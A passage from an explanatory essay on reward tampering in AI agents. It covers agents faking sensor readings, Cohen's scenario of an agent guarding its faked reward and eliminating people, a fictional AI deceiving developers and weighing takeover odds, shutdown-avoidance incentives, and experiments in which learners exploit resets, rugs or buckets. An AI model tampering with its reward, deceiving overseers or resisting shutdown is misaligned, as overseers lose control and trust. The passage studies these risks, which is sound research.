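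Changing the reward from −D to 1 − D reverses this. Plans rank the same under both rewards over a shift of fixed length, but with 1 − D each further hour of zero tension adds 1, so the robot has a reason to keep itself running. It would also have a reason under −D if its planner kept counting the tension that builds up in the basement after shutdown. Byrnes's point about maximising and minimising is correct for a fixed period, but where the reward's zero point is set matters when an agent can affect how long the reward is counted.

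### Guarding the faked signal

An agent that doesn't resist being switched off may still resist someone removing the bag. Cohen and colleagues expect a very advanced agent that has learned to control its reward to spend the rest of its time protecting that control. The University of Oxford's summary of their paper, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, gives the example of an agent that earns reward when its camera detects a smile, and so glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. Unlike a heroin addict, the agent can still think clearly, so it might eliminate anyone who could take the photograph away. Cohen says in the summary that it can always use more energy to build an "ever-more-secure fortress for its sensors".

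Cohen defended the idea in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. When a host asked whether the agent could simply seal itself in and keep people out, he replied, "But what if a comet comes?" The agent would raise its chance of full reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ if it could.

The host then suggested that an agent capable of building a comet defence would find it much easier to alter its own code. Cohen answered that this hack would not be enough on its own, because an agent that had only set a memory cell to its maximum would still expect someone to shut it down the next day. This is a good answer for an agent that plans beyond the next day and cares about total relief, and because relief is capped, we can say how much such an agent has at stake.

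Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 a year for a million years, and would lose all of it if its defences failed. Cutting the risk of failure from one in a million to one in ten million is worth

1,000,000 × 0.0000009 = 0.9

or nearly a full year's reward. A robot under the level design is in much the same position if a failed fake could cost it up to 1 every year. A robot under the relief design, with a single need, can lose at most 1 in total, because its software charges for the rise in tension once and not for every year that tension stays high. For this robot, the same comet defence is worth 0.0000009.

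The relief design therefore reduces the motive both to make a fake and to guard it, but only if the agent has a reason to avoid effort. An agent that can use energy freely will pursue even a gain of 0.0000009. Cohen doubts that effort will restrain the agent, because people feel that it is bad to use energy but it isn't clear how to build that feeling into a machine. Making energy one of a tension-reducing agent's needs seems to address this, but a robot that can fake its water reading may also be able to fake its charge reading, and the energy used would hardly matter to an agent with a large enough power supply.

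A designer could make the tension formula ignore small errors by treating any water need below 0.1 as zero. The robot would then rest when the floor was slightly damp, but it would still count a one-in-a-million chance of a soaked floor against a plan. To stop the robot from acting to reduce such small risks, the designer would also have to make its planner indifferent to small differences between plans.

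### Foresight and laziness

Slime Mold Time Mold address the worry that a resting agent might still gather power for later. This would be an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as resources and continued operation. They reply that people, dogs and squid don't spend all their free time gathering power, and that even people, the best planners of the three, often watch television. On this view, an agent seeks more power mainly when it lacks the means to meet its needs.

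Byrnes answers with a story about a startup founder called Joe. A mob boss credibly threatens to murder Joe's two children in exactly ten years. Joe starts collecting money for security staff and befriending the police chief. He takes care to stay alive and avoids meditation and drugs that might leave him content with the world as it is. Joe is as much an error-reducing agent as anyone, yet he does everything on the list. Byrnes thinks most people refrain from grabbing power because their social and moral drives make them want to follow norms and fit in, and a designer would have to work out how to build such drives into an AI.

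Joe shows that an agent whose needs have set points can still seek power. He doesn't refute the milder claim that agents seek power when their present means are inadequate, since his are inadequate. Even the milder claim is little reassurance about a robot with a bagged sensor. The robot's tension is zero today, but if it knows that the technician will inspect the basement on Friday, it can foresee a high reading. People often act on foreseen needs. Byrnes mentions that he sometimes skips a drink so that he won't need the toilet later, even though he doesn't need it at the time.

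Needs also return after they are satisfied. Byrnes notes that he has eaten about 40,000 meals and still wants the next one, and he uses this to warn against assuming that an AI will stop at what people consider enough. An AI that has designed a solar cell with 23% efficiency might go to extreme lengths to reach 23.1%.

A lazy AI would accept the decent design and stop working. Byrnes sees two problems with building one. First, someone else will build a tireless AI because it earns more. Second, the lazy AI may not stay lazy. It could disable the part of its code that makes effort unpleasant, or start a copy without that part and let the copy do the work. Either option takes little effort and gives slightly better results by the AI's own standard. Byrnes compares this to a person taking the stimulant Adderall.

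The argument about copies is strongest when the agent has much to gain from better results. A robot under the relief design gains almost nothing from a tireless guard for its sensor, so the few minutes needed to start one could outweigh the benefit. Under the level design, the robot has a long future to protect, so those few minutes are well spent. The argument about competition applies to both designs, because a customer who wants more than a dry floor has a reason to buy a different robot.

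### Satisfying an agent on purpose

If a satisfied agent is safer than a frustrated one, developers could give an AI the signal it wants before the AI tries to take it. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes this for preferences that developers did not intend but can easily meet, such as a desire for a high score. It compares these preferences to hunger. Good people get hungry too, but almost anyone will lie or steal if there is no other way to eat.

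The proposal's main example is Alex, a fictional AI from a takeover story by Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk. Alex wants reward and sometimes deceives its developers to get it. Punishing the deceptions they catch makes Alex better at hiding them, until it is confident enough to take control. In Redwood's version of the story, the developers give Alex a reward of 1 after every task unless they catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work. They use the reward to calculate an update to a set of model weights that they never deploy, so in effect they allow Alex to wirehead.

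Redwood suggests a way to find out how much payment is enough. The developers offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent. If all its unintended preferences are cheap, it should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is higher than

0.99 × (its confidence that the developers will keep paying)

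With 90% confidence, the threshold is about 89%. By comparison, an AI that expects only 30% of full reward from honest work, and nothing if a takeover fails, has a reason to attempt one whenever its chance of success exceeds 30%.

A small trial with the language model Claude Opus 4.6 shows how hard the first step may be. The author offered the model a choice between a $50 charity donation, with $5 more for doing a task well, and a 90% chance of something else it wanted. In one of two conversations the model chose the donation, and in the other it rejected both options. It generally denied having such hidden preferences, which could be true or could be what a model would write if it thought they were unwelcome.

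The proposal works only for an AI whose wants are limited. An AI that wants a high score on its current task is easy to satisfy, but one that wants to secure its reward for a million years is not. Redwood warns that satiation could backfire when an AI has both kinds of motive. If 90% of its motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the easy part leaves the desire for power to drive its behavior, though the AI would still have its rewards to lose if the developers caught it. Redwood also doesn't expect the method to restrain an AI that is vastly more capable than people and confident of winning.

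Commenters on drafts disagreed most about whether a satisfied AI would still do good work. Redwood compares the AI to a dog. A hungry dog obeys a trainer who controls the food, but hunger makes it less useful when the trainer can't see it or when it finds a spilled bag of food. Satiation therefore looks most promising for work that people can't easily check, such as AI safety research, where an unsatisfied AI might put its effort into looking successful.

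The leak robot's technician could try something similar by resetting the robot's tension to zero after every shift, unless he found a bag on the sensor. The robot would have less reason to bag the sensor, but also less reason to fix the leak. Redwood thinks some extra training might restore an AI's effort, but warns of "hedonic adaptation", in which the AI might work hard again because the easily provided rewards no longer satisfied it.

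## Does a limit on relief keep a learning agent at its task?

A cap on relief gives an ideal planner little reason to abandon its task and fake a sensor report. Metoyer tested whether the cap also keeps an agent at its task when it has to learn by trial and error. He rewarded simulated agents for finishing a task and for relieving their needs, and gave some of them an action that set every need to zero. Nearly all the agents with that action failed to learn the task, although finishing it would have earned them about twice the reward they got.

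### Two tasks, three needs and a reset

Both tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for testing learning algorithms. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The key is in another room, so the agent has to explore (Farama Foundation, *Key Corridor*). In both tasks the agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of the grid at a time.

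Finishing at step t, with a time limit of T, earns

task reward = 1 − 0.9 × t / T

and running out of time earns nothing. A DoorKey agent that finishes in 17 steps gets 0.98. According to Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, part of the MiniGrid documentation, classical reinforcement learning finds the task difficult because the reward is sparse. An agent that stumbles on the key gets no sign that it has done anything useful.

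Metoyer's three needs supply such signs. Each need starts an episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount at every step, up to a maximum of 1. In DoorKey, three kinds of event lower them:

- **Explore** falls by 0.1 when the agent gets a view it has not yet had in that episode.
- **Grasp** falls to zero when the agent picks something up.
- **Open** falls to zero when the agent unlocks, opens or closes a door.

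Metoyer rewards his agents under the relief design, so they lose reward as their needs grow. Picking up the key at the start lowers the grasp need from 0.5 to 0, which earns 0.25. The first new view lowers the explore need from 0.5 to 0.4, which earns 0.09. The amount of reward a slow agent loses depends on how fast its needs grow. A neglected need climbs from 0.5 to 1 in 80 steps at a growth rate of 1/160 per step, and in 20 steps at 1/40.

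Metoyer turned "done", one of the agent's seven actions, into the reset. It otherwise has no effect in either task. Pressing it at the start of an episode empties all three needs and earns the full 0.75 that the cap allows. Later presses only recover what the agent has lost as its needs grew. At the 1/160 growth rate, the agent loses about 0.012 in the ten steps after a press, and pressing again restores that amount. As the earlier calculation showed, an agent acting at random finds such a one-action tamper almost at once.

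The agents learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and adjusting the policy on that experience, and it limits how much the agent can gain from a large change in any one update. An entropy bonus, a small extra reward for unpredictable choices, encourages exploration. Each adjustment depends on an action's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the agent's network had estimated. In most runs, Metoyer also normalised the advantages, rescaling them within each group of 512 steps to a common average and spread.

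Each run lasted 2 million steps, and most settings had 20 runs with different random seeds. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent's success rate averaged at least 90% over the last tenth of training. He pre-registered his predictions by writing them down, along with the tests that would decide them, before training the agents. For the last three of the four registered rounds, he also recorded a digital fingerprint of the file, so readers can check that it hasn't changed since then.

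### Solve rates with and without the reset

In DoorKey, 71 of the 80 runs without a reset solved the task. On the same seeds with a reset, 2 of 80 did.

| Task and growth rate | Advantages | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | Normalised | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | Not normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | Normalised | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
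| DoorKey, 1/40 | Not normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | Normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Chance is a poor explanation for any of these gaps. If the reset had no effect, a gap as large as the smallest one, in the third row, would turn up about six times in 10,000. All nine runs that failed in that row without a reset had fallen into farming. The two successful DoorKey runs with a reset started from the same random seed, and both still pressed it more than five times per episode. Metoyer had expected 6 of the 20 KeyCorridor runs to succeed despite the reset, but none did.

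He also trained agents on the task reward alone. With normalised advantages, they solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding relief at the 1/160 rate raised this to 20, and adding the reset as well lowered it to 1. So relief helped until agents could get it directly by using the reset, and then they did worse than with no relief at all. In KeyCorridor, agents solved the task in all 20 runs on the task reward alone, and in none when they also had relief and a reset. The comparison isn't informative for DoorKey without normalisation, because agents trained on the task reward alone never solved it either.

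### Why the objective is not at fault

Metoyer shows that giving up the task was not the best way to earn reward, so these results do not simply confirm the argument that a faked report can be the best plan. An agent that never finishes gets no task reward, and the cap limits its relief to 0.75 however often it presses the reset. If any route to the goal earns more than 0.75 in total, the best plan must reach the goal.

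Such a route isn't guaranteed, because needs grow while the agent walks. Metoyer therefore generated 200 layouts of each task, had a program find the shortest solution to each, and replayed those solutions with the needs running. The DoorKey solutions took between 9 and 26 steps. For a 26-step solution with γ = 0.99, the total comes out as follows:

1. Pressing the reset on the first step earns 0.75.
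2. Reaching the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × 26/640 = 0.96. Discounting over the 25 steps before it shrinks this to 0.75.
3. The sum is 1.50, and the growing needs take back a little of it.

Metoyer allowed a second press just before the goal if it helped. At the growth rates he used to train agents with a reset, the best path of this kind earned at least 1.462 on every layout. The trained agents earned between 0.69 and 0.72.

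The best plan therefore tampers, much as the leak robot did best by bagging its sensor and then mending the pipe, but it gains very little by tampering. Metoyer calculated the best plan exactly on a smaller grid with two of the three needs. At the 1/160 rate, it presses the reset once, on the first step, and reaches the goal in 12 steps, gaining 0.012 over the best plan that never presses. At 1/40, it presses twice and gains 0.048.

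These plans rely on a view of the whole grid, while the agents saw only a patch of it, and Metoyer didn't work out the best policy for an agent with that limited view. However, his runs without a reset are strong evidence that the limited view wasn't the obstacle. At the 1/160 rate with normalised advantages, agents with the same view learned to reach the goal in about 20 steps and almost never pressed "done". Their policies would have worked equally well with the reset connected, so the agents trained with the reset could have learned the same behaviour, but they didn't.

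Metoyer made the layout checks after seeing the results, and had registered only the small-grid calculation in advance. This matters less than it would for a statistical test, because a single path that earns more than 0.75 is conclusive for its layout no matter when it is found.

### What the agents did instead

Agents with the reset picked up the key in DoorKey in 73–92% of episodes, depending on the setting, but opened the door in only 14–17%. An average episode lasted more than 600 steps, close to the time limit. The agents were still choosing their actions almost at random. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable a policy is, reaches its maximum of 1.946 when all seven actions are equally likely. Median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four settings with a reset, compared with 0.07 to 1.14 without one.

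It is tempting to say that these agents learned to tamper. All 80 pressed the reset more than five times per episode, which was Metoyer's registered threshold for habitual tampering. But the 91 or so presses of an agent acting at random would pass that threshold too, so the label mostly shows that the episodes were long. The share of steps spent on "done" is a better guide:

| DoorKey setting | "Done" resets the needs | "Done" does nothing |
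|---|---|---|
| 1/160, normalised | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/160, not normalised | 9.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/40, normalised | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/40, not normalised | 18.9% | 1.9% |

An agent acting at random would press the reset on 14.3% of steps. The trained agents pressed it less often than that when needs grew slowly and more often when needs grew quickly, so they did respond to the reset. The response was much stronger early in training. After 200,000 steps, agents with normalised advantages pressed it on 25% of steps at the slow rate and 71% at the fast rate. These percentages later fell to the figures in the table.

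The agents kept their tension low whatever their press rate. When Metoyer replayed the trained policies on his 200 layouts, average tension was between 0.018 and 0.043, compared with 0.75 at the start of an episode. The agents obtained 93–96% of the relief that the cap allowed.

The training logs led Metoyer to drop his original view that tampering pushed out behaviour the agents had already learned. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only 7 ever reached a 10% success rate before falling to half their peak or less. The rest reached the goal by accident and never learned from it. Metoyer concludes that PPO fails to learn the task while its press rate adjusts to the growth of the needs, which is a safer claim than that PPO learns to tamper.

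These runs therefore add little to the dispute over whether trained agents come to want reward. An agent that pursued reward effectively would have gone to the green square, and so would an agent that cared about green squares. The agent failed at the task without acquiring either goal, a possibility that neither side of the dispute had focused on.

### Putting a price on the reset

Metoyer next charged the agents for each press, using DoorKey at the 1/160 rate with normalised advantages.

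| Price per press | Solved | Steps spent on the reset | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

The recovery happens at a penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, and Metoyer tested no values in between. On the small grid, the best plan stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds 0.0114, also in this range. The threshold may be higher in the full task, because a press there relieves three needs and the small grid has only two.

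He had predicted that with a penalty of 0.1 per press, 17 of the 20 agents would keep pressing and only 3 would solve the task. Instead, 7 kept pressing at least once per episode, and all 20 solved the task. This is less surprising once the penalties are added up. At 0.01 per press, the typical agent pressed 27 times in an episode and lost 0.27, well below the 0.75 of relief available. At 0.1 per press, the same habit would lose it 2.7, so an agent that put off the task and kept pressing would lose reward overall.

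Even when the penalty for using the reset was large enough to bring agents back to the task, they learned more slowly than agents with no reset. Averaged over all of training, agents succeeded in 60% of episodes with a penalty of 0.1 and 82% with a penalty of 1, compared with 90% when they had no reset.

Penalizing an agent for tampering requires detecting the tampering, which a real designer may be unable to do. Metoyer's software can detect every press of the reset because the reset is one of the seven actions it handles. To penalize the leak robot for bagging its sensor, an engineer would first have to detect the bag, using some reading that the robot couldn't also falsify. A penalty is easier to apply when tampering goes through a known command, such as a call to the function that writes to the robot's memory. Effort might also discourage tampering without any detector, for example if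 the bag is awkward to fit.

### A possible explanation, so far untested

Metoyer proposes a three-part explanation for why learning failed, but says he has not tested it. First, an agent that acts almost at random presses the reset so often that it already collects most of the available relief. Second, the agent then learns from the relief signal mostly when to press. Third, the frequent small rewards for pressing compete with the rare reward for reaching the goal. Normalisation could make this worse, because the frequent rewards help determine how PPO scales the rare one.

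Judging by the logs, this competition would be lopsided. At the 1/160 rate with normalised advantages, a typical agent with a reset ended training with a success rate of about 2%, in episodes of about 635 steps. It therefore succeeded about once every 30,000 steps and pressed the reset about 1,800 times in that span.

The relief formula suggests that the reset also contributes by keeping needs low, which removes most of the guidance that made relief useful. Without a reset, picking up the key early in an episode earns about 0.25. With an average tension of 0.035 spread evenly over three needs, each need is about 0.11, and picking up the key earns only about 0.01. The reward for opening the door shrinks in the same way.

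Other results in the study suggest that this guidance mattered most. Metoyer had predicted that needs that grow back would speed up learning by penalizing delay. There was no sign of this benefit. Agents whose needs never grew back first solved DoorKey after a median of about 283,000 steps, while agents with needs growing at 1/160 took about 312,000. With the explore need alone, agents solved DoorKey in none of 20 runs at the 1/160 rate and 11 of 20 at 1/640, while agents with a standard bonus for new views solved it in 17. He concluded that relief had helped mainly because he had written the key and the door into the needs by hand.

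Losing the hints could explain the failures without normalisation, where agents trained on the task reward alone never solved DoorKey either. But it can't fully explain the failures with normalisation, where agents with no hints solved the task in 11 of 20 runs and agents with the reset solved it in only 1. The reset must have made learning harder than it would have been with no relief signal, and Metoyer's competition between frequent and rare rewards is a reasonable explanation.

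There is little direct evidence for it. Pressing rose before success declined in all seven runs where he could time both events, but he couldn't make that comparison in 73 other runs. His data also can't isolate the effect of normalisation. Agents with a reset still failed when he turned normalisation off, but turning it off also stopped agents from learning on the task reward alone, which is an obvious alternative explanation for the failure.

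### Farming without a reset

An agent without the reset can still farm, by dropping the key and picking it up again. Metoyer counted an agent as farming if it failed the task and made more than five rewarded repeats per episode. He had trouble with this rule, because agents that have learned nothing also pick up and drop the key by chance in long episodes. The rule twice mislabelled such agents, and he doesn't trust it for agents with a reset. In the runs without one, and with normalised advantages, farming in DoorKey rose steeply with the growth rate:

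| Growth per step | Runs that ended in farming |
|---|---|
| 1/640 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/80 | 0 of 10 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20 (in each of two rounds) |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |
| 1/20 | 10 of 10 (9 under a later version of the rule) |

Farming produced a net loss. In the replays at 1/20, agents tried to pick up a key between 137 and 184 times per episode. This kept the grasp need low while the other two needs rose almost to their maximum of 1. Starting tension was 0.75, so an episode that ends with two needs near 1 has a total relief of about 0.75 − 2 = −1.25. The agents' totals were between −1.54 and −1.27. The cap only limits gains, so it did not stop agents from settling into a habit that lost reward.

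Needs that grow this quickly make the task less rewarding. On 35 of the 200 layouts, the shortest route to the goal earned no more than 0.75. Metoyer had to add one drop and re-grab of the key to find routes that beat the cap on every layout, and the worst of these earned 0.966. The best route he found therefore usually repeats a rewarded event once, but it still ends at the goal.

He hasn't found out why agents farm. In the second round, he predicted farming from a formula for how much tension a drop-and-re-grab loop saves, given the growth rate, the discount factor γ and the weight on relief. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 should have cut farming to at most 2 runs in 10, but it stayed at 7. He then proposed that agents get stuck in farming before they first find the goal. If so, starting them in the goal room early in training should have cut farming to at most 4 runs in 20, but 10 runs farmed,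 compared with 9 without the head start.

Normalisation does seem to matter. When Metoyer turned it off, no agent rewarded for relief farmed DoorKey in any of 100 runs at the two growth rates he tried. But turning it off does not always prevent farming, because the agents that farmed the uncapped event bonus described earlier had also trained without normalisation.

The pattern also did not appear in KeyCorridor. Metoyer predicted that 12 of 20 agents would farm there at the 1/20 rate, and none did. They made repeated pick-ups early in training, typically peaking at about 28 per episode, then dropped the habit and solved the task. Agents learned KeyCorridor faster than DoorKey, so the habit may have had less time to take hold. The reset, by contrast, prevented learning in both tasks.

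### How much weight the study can bear

The study is a preprint by a single author, Metoyer, at Northeastern University. Of its 23 hypotheses, 9 were not supported, and Metoyer reports all of them along with 13 corrections. Most of the unsupported hypotheses concern explanations, such as why agents farm or what normalisation does. The central prediction, that the reset would displace the task, passed all four registered tests in DoorKey and both in KeyCorridor. The evidence that the reset displaces the task is therefore much stronger than the evidence about why it does.

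Pre-registration offers less protection here than it would with an independent registry. The fingerprints show that nobody has altered the files since Metoyer took the fingerprints, but he supplied the times himself and didn't deposit the files anywhere at that stage. He reports locking the last three rounds within about thirteen hours. The largest effects would be impressive even without registration, since choosing a favourable test would make little difference to a result of 20 solved runs against none.

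It is less clear how far the result extends beyond this learner. Apart from turning normalisation off and one run with a different discount factor, Metoyer used a single configuration of PPO. He never varied the entropy bonus, which could matter a great deal because the failing policies were so close to maximum entropy. A smaller bonus might let agents commit to useful actions sooner, or might make them commit to the reset. He also didn't vary the learning rate or network size, and he tested no algorithm that plans with a model.

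Metoyer's reset is also unusually convenient, since it is available at every step, takes a single action and empties every need at once. A leak robot would have to find a bag and carry it to the sensor, and its other needs would remain. The earlier discovery calculation suggests that tampering would be far rarer in early training if it took several steps, so the agent might learn the task before it first satisfied its needs by tampering. Metoyer didn't test a reset that was harder to reach. The success with a penalty of 0.1 is some evidence that modest obstacles would help, although a penalty discourages presses without making the reset harder to find.

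A software fault adds a smaller uncertainty. During training, the program that detected events missed every door opening in the first episode of each of the 16 parallel copies of the grid. It also missed key and door events on the last step of any episode. The fault affected runs with and without the reset, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them, but Metoyer can't say how training would have gone without it. The cap holds regardless of which events the program detects.

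No independent replication appears to exist yet. In the nearest separate work, *Minding Motivation* (2025), Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues measured how three kinds of exploration reward change the behaviour of agents in MiniGrid, including the same DoorKey grid. They were also concerned that agents pursue an added reward at the expense of the game, and Metoyer reports that a correction designed to leave the best policy unchanged reduced some of that behaviour. Exploration rewards have no set point, so the comparison doesn't test whether a cap helps. Repeating Metoyer's experiment would take little computing time, since all his runs together took about 16 hours on one desktop computer. The entropy bonus would be a sensible first thing to change.

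## Do simple trained agents find and use sensor tampering?

Metoyer's agents gave up a task that would have earned them more than the reset did. Most other experiments on tampering instead place an agent in a small world where a false reading earns at least as much as doing the task. Tampering is already the best plan, or tied for best, so the main open question is whether the agent discovers it.

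### Demonstrations from 2016 to 2019

*AIXIjs* shows how an agent can find a way to tamper with its rewards by planning, without trying it first. The agent plans six steps ahead in a maze that contains a reward-rewriting tile. At first it searches for a dispenser that gives ordinary rewards. As soon as the tile comes within six steps, it drops the search, heads straight there, and does nothing useful after it arrives. It had never stood on the tile before, so it must have been acting on its model's prediction.

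*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested agents that learn by trial and error. The agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and at every step it earns reward for each plant that looks watered. One cell of the grid holds a bucket. While the agent stands there, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered. Actual watering can't keep every plant wet for long, because the agent can water only one at a time and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. A plant watered 20 steps ago has a 46% chance of being dry. The bucket is also easy to discover, since the agent only has to walk onto one cell.

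Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket, and both scored poorly on a hidden count of the plants that were really watered. The result is less informative about how reliably a learner finds the bucket, because Leike and colleagues ran 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter. If "worst" means the lowest reward, the missing runs may include some that never found it. They also ask whether the test is fair. Nothing in the agent's reward tells it that the bucket is a cheat and not an ingenious solution, such as turning on a sprinkler. (*AI Safety Gridworlds* has since found a second use, in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which gives the tomato task to language models.)

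Also in 2017, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, measured how much true reward an agent loses when its sensor is faulty. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it full reward. Their experiment uses a grid of 25 tiles. Several goal tiles are worth 0.9 per step, and empty tiles are worth 0.1. One faulty tile reports a reward of 1 but is really worth nothing. The agent can collect this false reward by standing on the tile, without altering anything. The averages below come from 100 runs of a million steps.

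| Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The faulty tile gives only 0.1 more reward than a goal tile, yet the Q-learning agent spent almost all its time there. Softmax Q-learning, which favours actions with higher estimated value but doesn't always choose the highest, did little better.

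The quantiliser, the remedy they tested, visits every tile, lists those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. All three thresholds produce the same list, the goal tiles and the faulty tile, which is why the results are so similar. With four goal tiles, the agent would pick a genuine one four times in five and average a true reward of 0.72, though any single run would end up near 0.9 or near 0. The method therefore depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones. A leak robot with one way to mend a joint and five ways to fool the sensor would usually fool the sensor if it picked at random from the plans that end in a dry reading.

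Everitt and colleagues also prove that cross-checking can work, though they didn't test it in the grid. An ordinary learner observes the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where the sensor is wrong. A robot that could also ask someone in the kitchen could check that reading. If at most q places give false readings, and the agent can judge a spot from more than 2q places, a majority vote gives the true reward. With one possible fault, three separate views of the floor would be enough, provided the robot can't put bags over two of them.

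*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) examines agents that can access some of their own internal parts, as the leak robot can access its memory. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) cites this work as an example of simulated wireheading.

### Noise and drugs

Some agents get stuck on a worthless source of reward even though all their sensors work. The best-known case is the "noisy TV", which Burda and colleagues studied in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). A curious agent earns reward for observations it fails to predict. A screen of random noise stays unpredictable, so the agent can stay in front of it and ignore the rest of the world. The *AIXIjs* demonstrations include a similar case. Two agents that valued unpredictable observations fixated on a source of noise and stopped exploring, while a third, which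 valued what it learned from an observation, explored normally.

The noise is real, and the agent measures its surprise accurately, but the designer chose the wrong thing to measure. A better objective removed the problem in the third agent, but it would not do so for a robot with a bag over its sensor.

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), Behzadan and colleagues added a drug-like reward to the video game Snake. The snake does eat the drug, and the game gives the reward its rules specify. No reading is false, so this too belongs with farming and other reward hacking that leaves the measurement intact. It is closer to wireheading in spirit, though, because the reward draws the agent away from what is good for it.

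### Dirt under the rug

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents the world closest to the leak robot and its bag. A cleaning robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can vacuum up the dirt and carry it to the bin one piece at a time, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't read as dirty. The count starts at 20 and can reach 24, because the sensor never counts the bin's cell.

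During training the robot earns the change in this count from one step to the next. Osei doesn't use the language of drives, but this is the relief design. If tension is the number of cells that read dirty, the reward is the fall in tension, and a whole episode can pay at most 4. (The robot also gets small hints for moving towards dirt or, when it is carrying some, towards the bin. These hints have a form that leaves the best policy unchanged.)

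Covering a piece of dirt earns 1 with a single action. Vacuuming it also earns 1, because that empties the cell, but the robot must then visit the bin before it can pick up another piece, and the delivery earns nothing. Osei confirmed with two hand-written programs that the methods produce nearly the same sensor readings. On 20 random layouts, the program that covered dirt finished with an average count of 24.0 and no deliveries, while the program that vacuumed finished with an average count of 23.9 and an average of 3.6 deliveries.

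Rugs therefore give the same total reward as deliveries, but sooner. They are also much easier to discover. A robot standing on dirt and choosing at random covers it with a rug one time in six, whereas a delivery requires vacuuming the dirt, walking to the bin and vacuuming again there.

Osei trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each action, on the sensor's signal for 500 episodes of 40 steps. The final policy covered two cells and delivered nothing. Its count was 23, nearly the maximum. That count means three cells had stopped reading dirty, which is slightly inconsistent with the total gain of 2 that Osei gives for the same run, but the inconsistency doesn't affect the finding that the policy made no deliveries.

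The result supports the earlier calculation, in which a robot rewarded for relief, with no bonus for a finished repair, chose the bag to save a little effort. Here the rug was faster and took less effort.

### What a penalty for covering requires

Osei then added a penalty of 2 each time the robot covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still holding dirt when the episode ended. Covering a cell now gave the robot a net reward of -1. The new robot also trained for longer (800 episodes), and half of every batch of training data came from 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning.

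| Final policy | Sensor reward only | Penalty and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Cells covered | 2 | 0 |

An exact rule connects these numbers. Every piece of dirt that stops registering on the sensor ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's grip. If a trick is either of the last two, then

gain in sensor count = deliveries + tricks

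The penalized robot had a gain of 3 but made only 2 deliveries, so one unit of the gain came from a trick. The robot covered nothing, so it must have ended the episode holding a third piece of dirt, although Osei describes the policy as free of abandonment. The fourth piece was still on the floor.

Osei derives a guarantee from the rule. If the software ends an episode before the robot exceeds K tricks, deliveries are at least the gain minus K in every episode, not just on average. Osei hasn't yet tested this version. The guarantee also doesn't ensure effort, since a robot that stands still satisfies it.

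The rule has a less welcome consequence. Anyone who can count the tricks can subtract them from the gain and get the number of deliveries. With a penalty of 2 per trick, and leaving out the hints, the robot's total training reward was

gain − 2 × tricks = deliveries − tricks

Osei stresses that the robot was never trained on the true objective, but this total includes it. The method, like Metoyer's penalty for each press, also works only if the software can detect the tampering. An engineer who could detect every bag in a basement would already have a good measure of whether the floor was dry.

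It is hard to judge how much the penalty alone contributed. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the unpenalized robot. This suggests that a penalty can make covering unattractive without teaching the robot to deliver. Metoyer's agents did recover under a penalty with no demonstrations, but they also received relief for picking up the key and opening the door, which guided them towards the task. Osei used a single layout and reports neither repeat runs with other random seeds nor results for demonstrations without a penalty.

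### Blocking the camera

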